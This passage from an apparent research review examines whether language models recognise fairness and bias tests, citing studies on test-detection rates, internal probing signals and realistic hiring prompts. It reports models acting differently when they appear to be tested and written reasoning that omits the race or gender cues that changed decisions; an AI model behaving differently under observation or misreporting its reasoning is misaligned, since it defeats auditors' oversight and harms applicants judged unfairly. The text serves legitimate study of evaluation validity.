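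The 2% figure may be too low. A program searched the answers for fixed keywords, and nobody checked its classifications independently. A model might also recognise a test without mentioning it. Orne described a similar difficulty with human participants, who may spoil their contribution if they admit they guessed the hypothesis. The experimenter doesn't want to lose their data, so both have a reason not to pursue the question.

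The models also differed widely. When given the list, Claude Sonnet 5 labeled 10% of single applications as fairness tests, while Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled 96% that way. A high recognition rate for one model may therefore reflect a tendency to choose that option.

### How well models recognise tests in general

A fair measure of test recognition has to include real conversations as well as tests, because otherwise a model that labels everything a test would get a perfect score. Researchers often use the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

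Suppose a leading question adds 0.2 to every score. A test that scored 0.7 now scores 0.9, and a real conversation that scored 0.4 now scores 0.6. A researcher who treats every score above 0.5 as recognition of a test will misclassify the real conversation. The AUROC stays the same because the test still ranks higher than the real conversation, but the AUROC can't correct for a question that misleads the model more about some conversations than others.

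According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Needham and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognize that they are being tested. They tested nine models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, and the highest AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks. Li and colleagues then tested 12 newer models on 746 transcripts. AUROCs ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each closed developer did best.

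The choice of question also affected the results. Needham and colleagues chose five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. Choosing questions for each model separately raised the AUROC by up to 0.08. On two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 almost never identified a test when Li and colleagues asked about the motivation behind the request, but it did so more than 89% of the time when they asked where the same transcripts came from.

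A model may also react to the style of a transcript. Every judge rated real conversations with Claude models as more like ordinary use than those with GPT or Gemini models. Which model wrote the replies explained about 11% of the variation in the judges' scores for real conversations, although it should have explained none.

Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on test awareness, since a model that can't recognize a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has yet verified.

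### What models represent and what they write

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that a simple statistical classifier can distinguish tests from ordinary use by reading a model's internal activity. This suggests that models could readily identify current tests of deception as artificial.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared this internal signal with what six open models wrote. At the best layer of each model, the signal separated tests from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions gave no sign that it suspected a test. The signal correlated only weakly with whether an answer mentioned a test (below 0.19 for every model).

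A model's failure to mention being tested is therefore weak evidence that it didn't recognise the test. The internal signal is also open to doubt. The real conversations and test questions differed in subject and style, so a classifier could separate them partly by those differences.

AI companies now report such measurements in system cards, the documents they publish about new models. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports that the rate of remarks about being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic document reporting that an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because such remarks were too common for the results to be reliable.

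These figures come mainly from tests of whether models deceive or disobey people, which often place the model in an elaborate invented situation. A short request to score a job application gives fewer clues that it is a test, and the five models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study never spontaneously described a single application as a fairness test.

### Changing the answer without recognising a test

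A model can respond to features typical of tests without representing the prompt as a test. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, gave six open models prompts about people with physical attributes such as baldness or long hair and measured the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it gave an instruction. One version asked for the word that came to mind, and another for the gendered pronoun.

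Mentioning gender and adding an instruction moved about half of the probability from one pronoun to another in most models, with the mention of gender generally having the larger effect. Prompts that looked more like bias tests made "he" less likely and "they" more likely. Gao and Kreiss also reworded two published bias tests to make gender more prominent, which changed the measured bias and sometimes reversed its direction.

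They don't think evaluation awareness is needed to explain this. Text that discusses gender bias probably uses "they" more often than other text, and a model that has learned this pattern will reproduce it. Asking for a pronoun instead of a word also changes the question, so some difference in the answers is unsurprising. Whatever the cause, auditors have the same practical problem, because the test prompts produce different answers than users' prompts do.

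### More realistic hiring prompts

If the form of a test makes models behave better, more realistic prompts should reveal more bias. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested this in hiring. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. In simple prompts based on earlier audits, these instructions kept the racial and gender gaps close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

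Interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. When the prompt described Meta, Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points.

Meta's description of its culture includes phrases praising diversity, which might have encouraged the models to favour minorities. Karvonen and Marks removed those phrases, but the gaps remained about as large. Asking the models to explain their reasoning before deciding eliminated the racial gap under the Meta description, but the gap returned when the researchers added the 10% limit. They had to replace Claude 4 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that test because the newer model rejected almost everyone.

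In one condition, Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions on 63 résumés changed with the signalled race or gender, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. A hospital or employer that reviews a model's explanations could therefore miss a difference in treatment that comparing matched cases would reveal.

These results show that a null finding from a simple prompt may not hold in a realistic one. They don't show that the models recognised the simple prompt as a test. Adding company details also changes the task, and limiting acceptances changes how many candidates are close to the cutoff, which can widen a gap in percentage points. Every gap favoured minorities, so the realistic prompts did not expose a hidden prejudice against them.

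Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring result has the same limitation. They asked for a number or a decision in a few sentences, and their prompts included no company, culture or quota. An employer whose prompt contains those details would need to test that prompt.

Karvonen and Marks also found a remedy that worked across their prompts. They located the directions in a model's internal activity that represent race and gender, then moved each applicant's position on them to a neutral midpoint. The remaining gaps were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The method also reduced gaps that arose when a résumé mentioned a historically Black college instead of a distinctive name. It requires access to the model's internal activity, so an outside auditor can't use it on a closed model.

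### Testing whether recognition changes the answer

The best evidence that recognition itself affects results comes from experiments that strengthen or weaken a model's internal signal of recognition. Li and colleagues cite several in which this changed behaviour relevant to safety, including some in Anthropic's system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Comparable evidence for audits of names is lacking. High recognition rates in transparent audits show only that models can identify the test, and different answers in disguised audits may have causes other than recognition.

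An auditor could measure how recognizing the test affects a model's judgments by adapting experiments on people. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) propose deliberately creating demand effects to see how far they could move a result. In a hiring audit, the prompt could state at random either that the applications are real or that they belong to a fairness test. Suppose a model invites Black applicants 4 percentage points more often than white applicants under the first statement and equally often under the second. The choice of statement then changes the racial gap by 4 points.

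But the word "fairness" might change the answer even if the model had already recognized the test, because the word points to a standard to follow. A third version could describe the prompt as a test of decision quality. Recognition would be the likelier cause if the gap disappeared with both test descriptions, while the mention of a standard would be likelier if it disappeared only when the prompt mentioned fairness. The auditor would also have to check whether the model treated the prompt's statement as true, since a prompt emphasizing that the applicants are real may itself look like part of a test.
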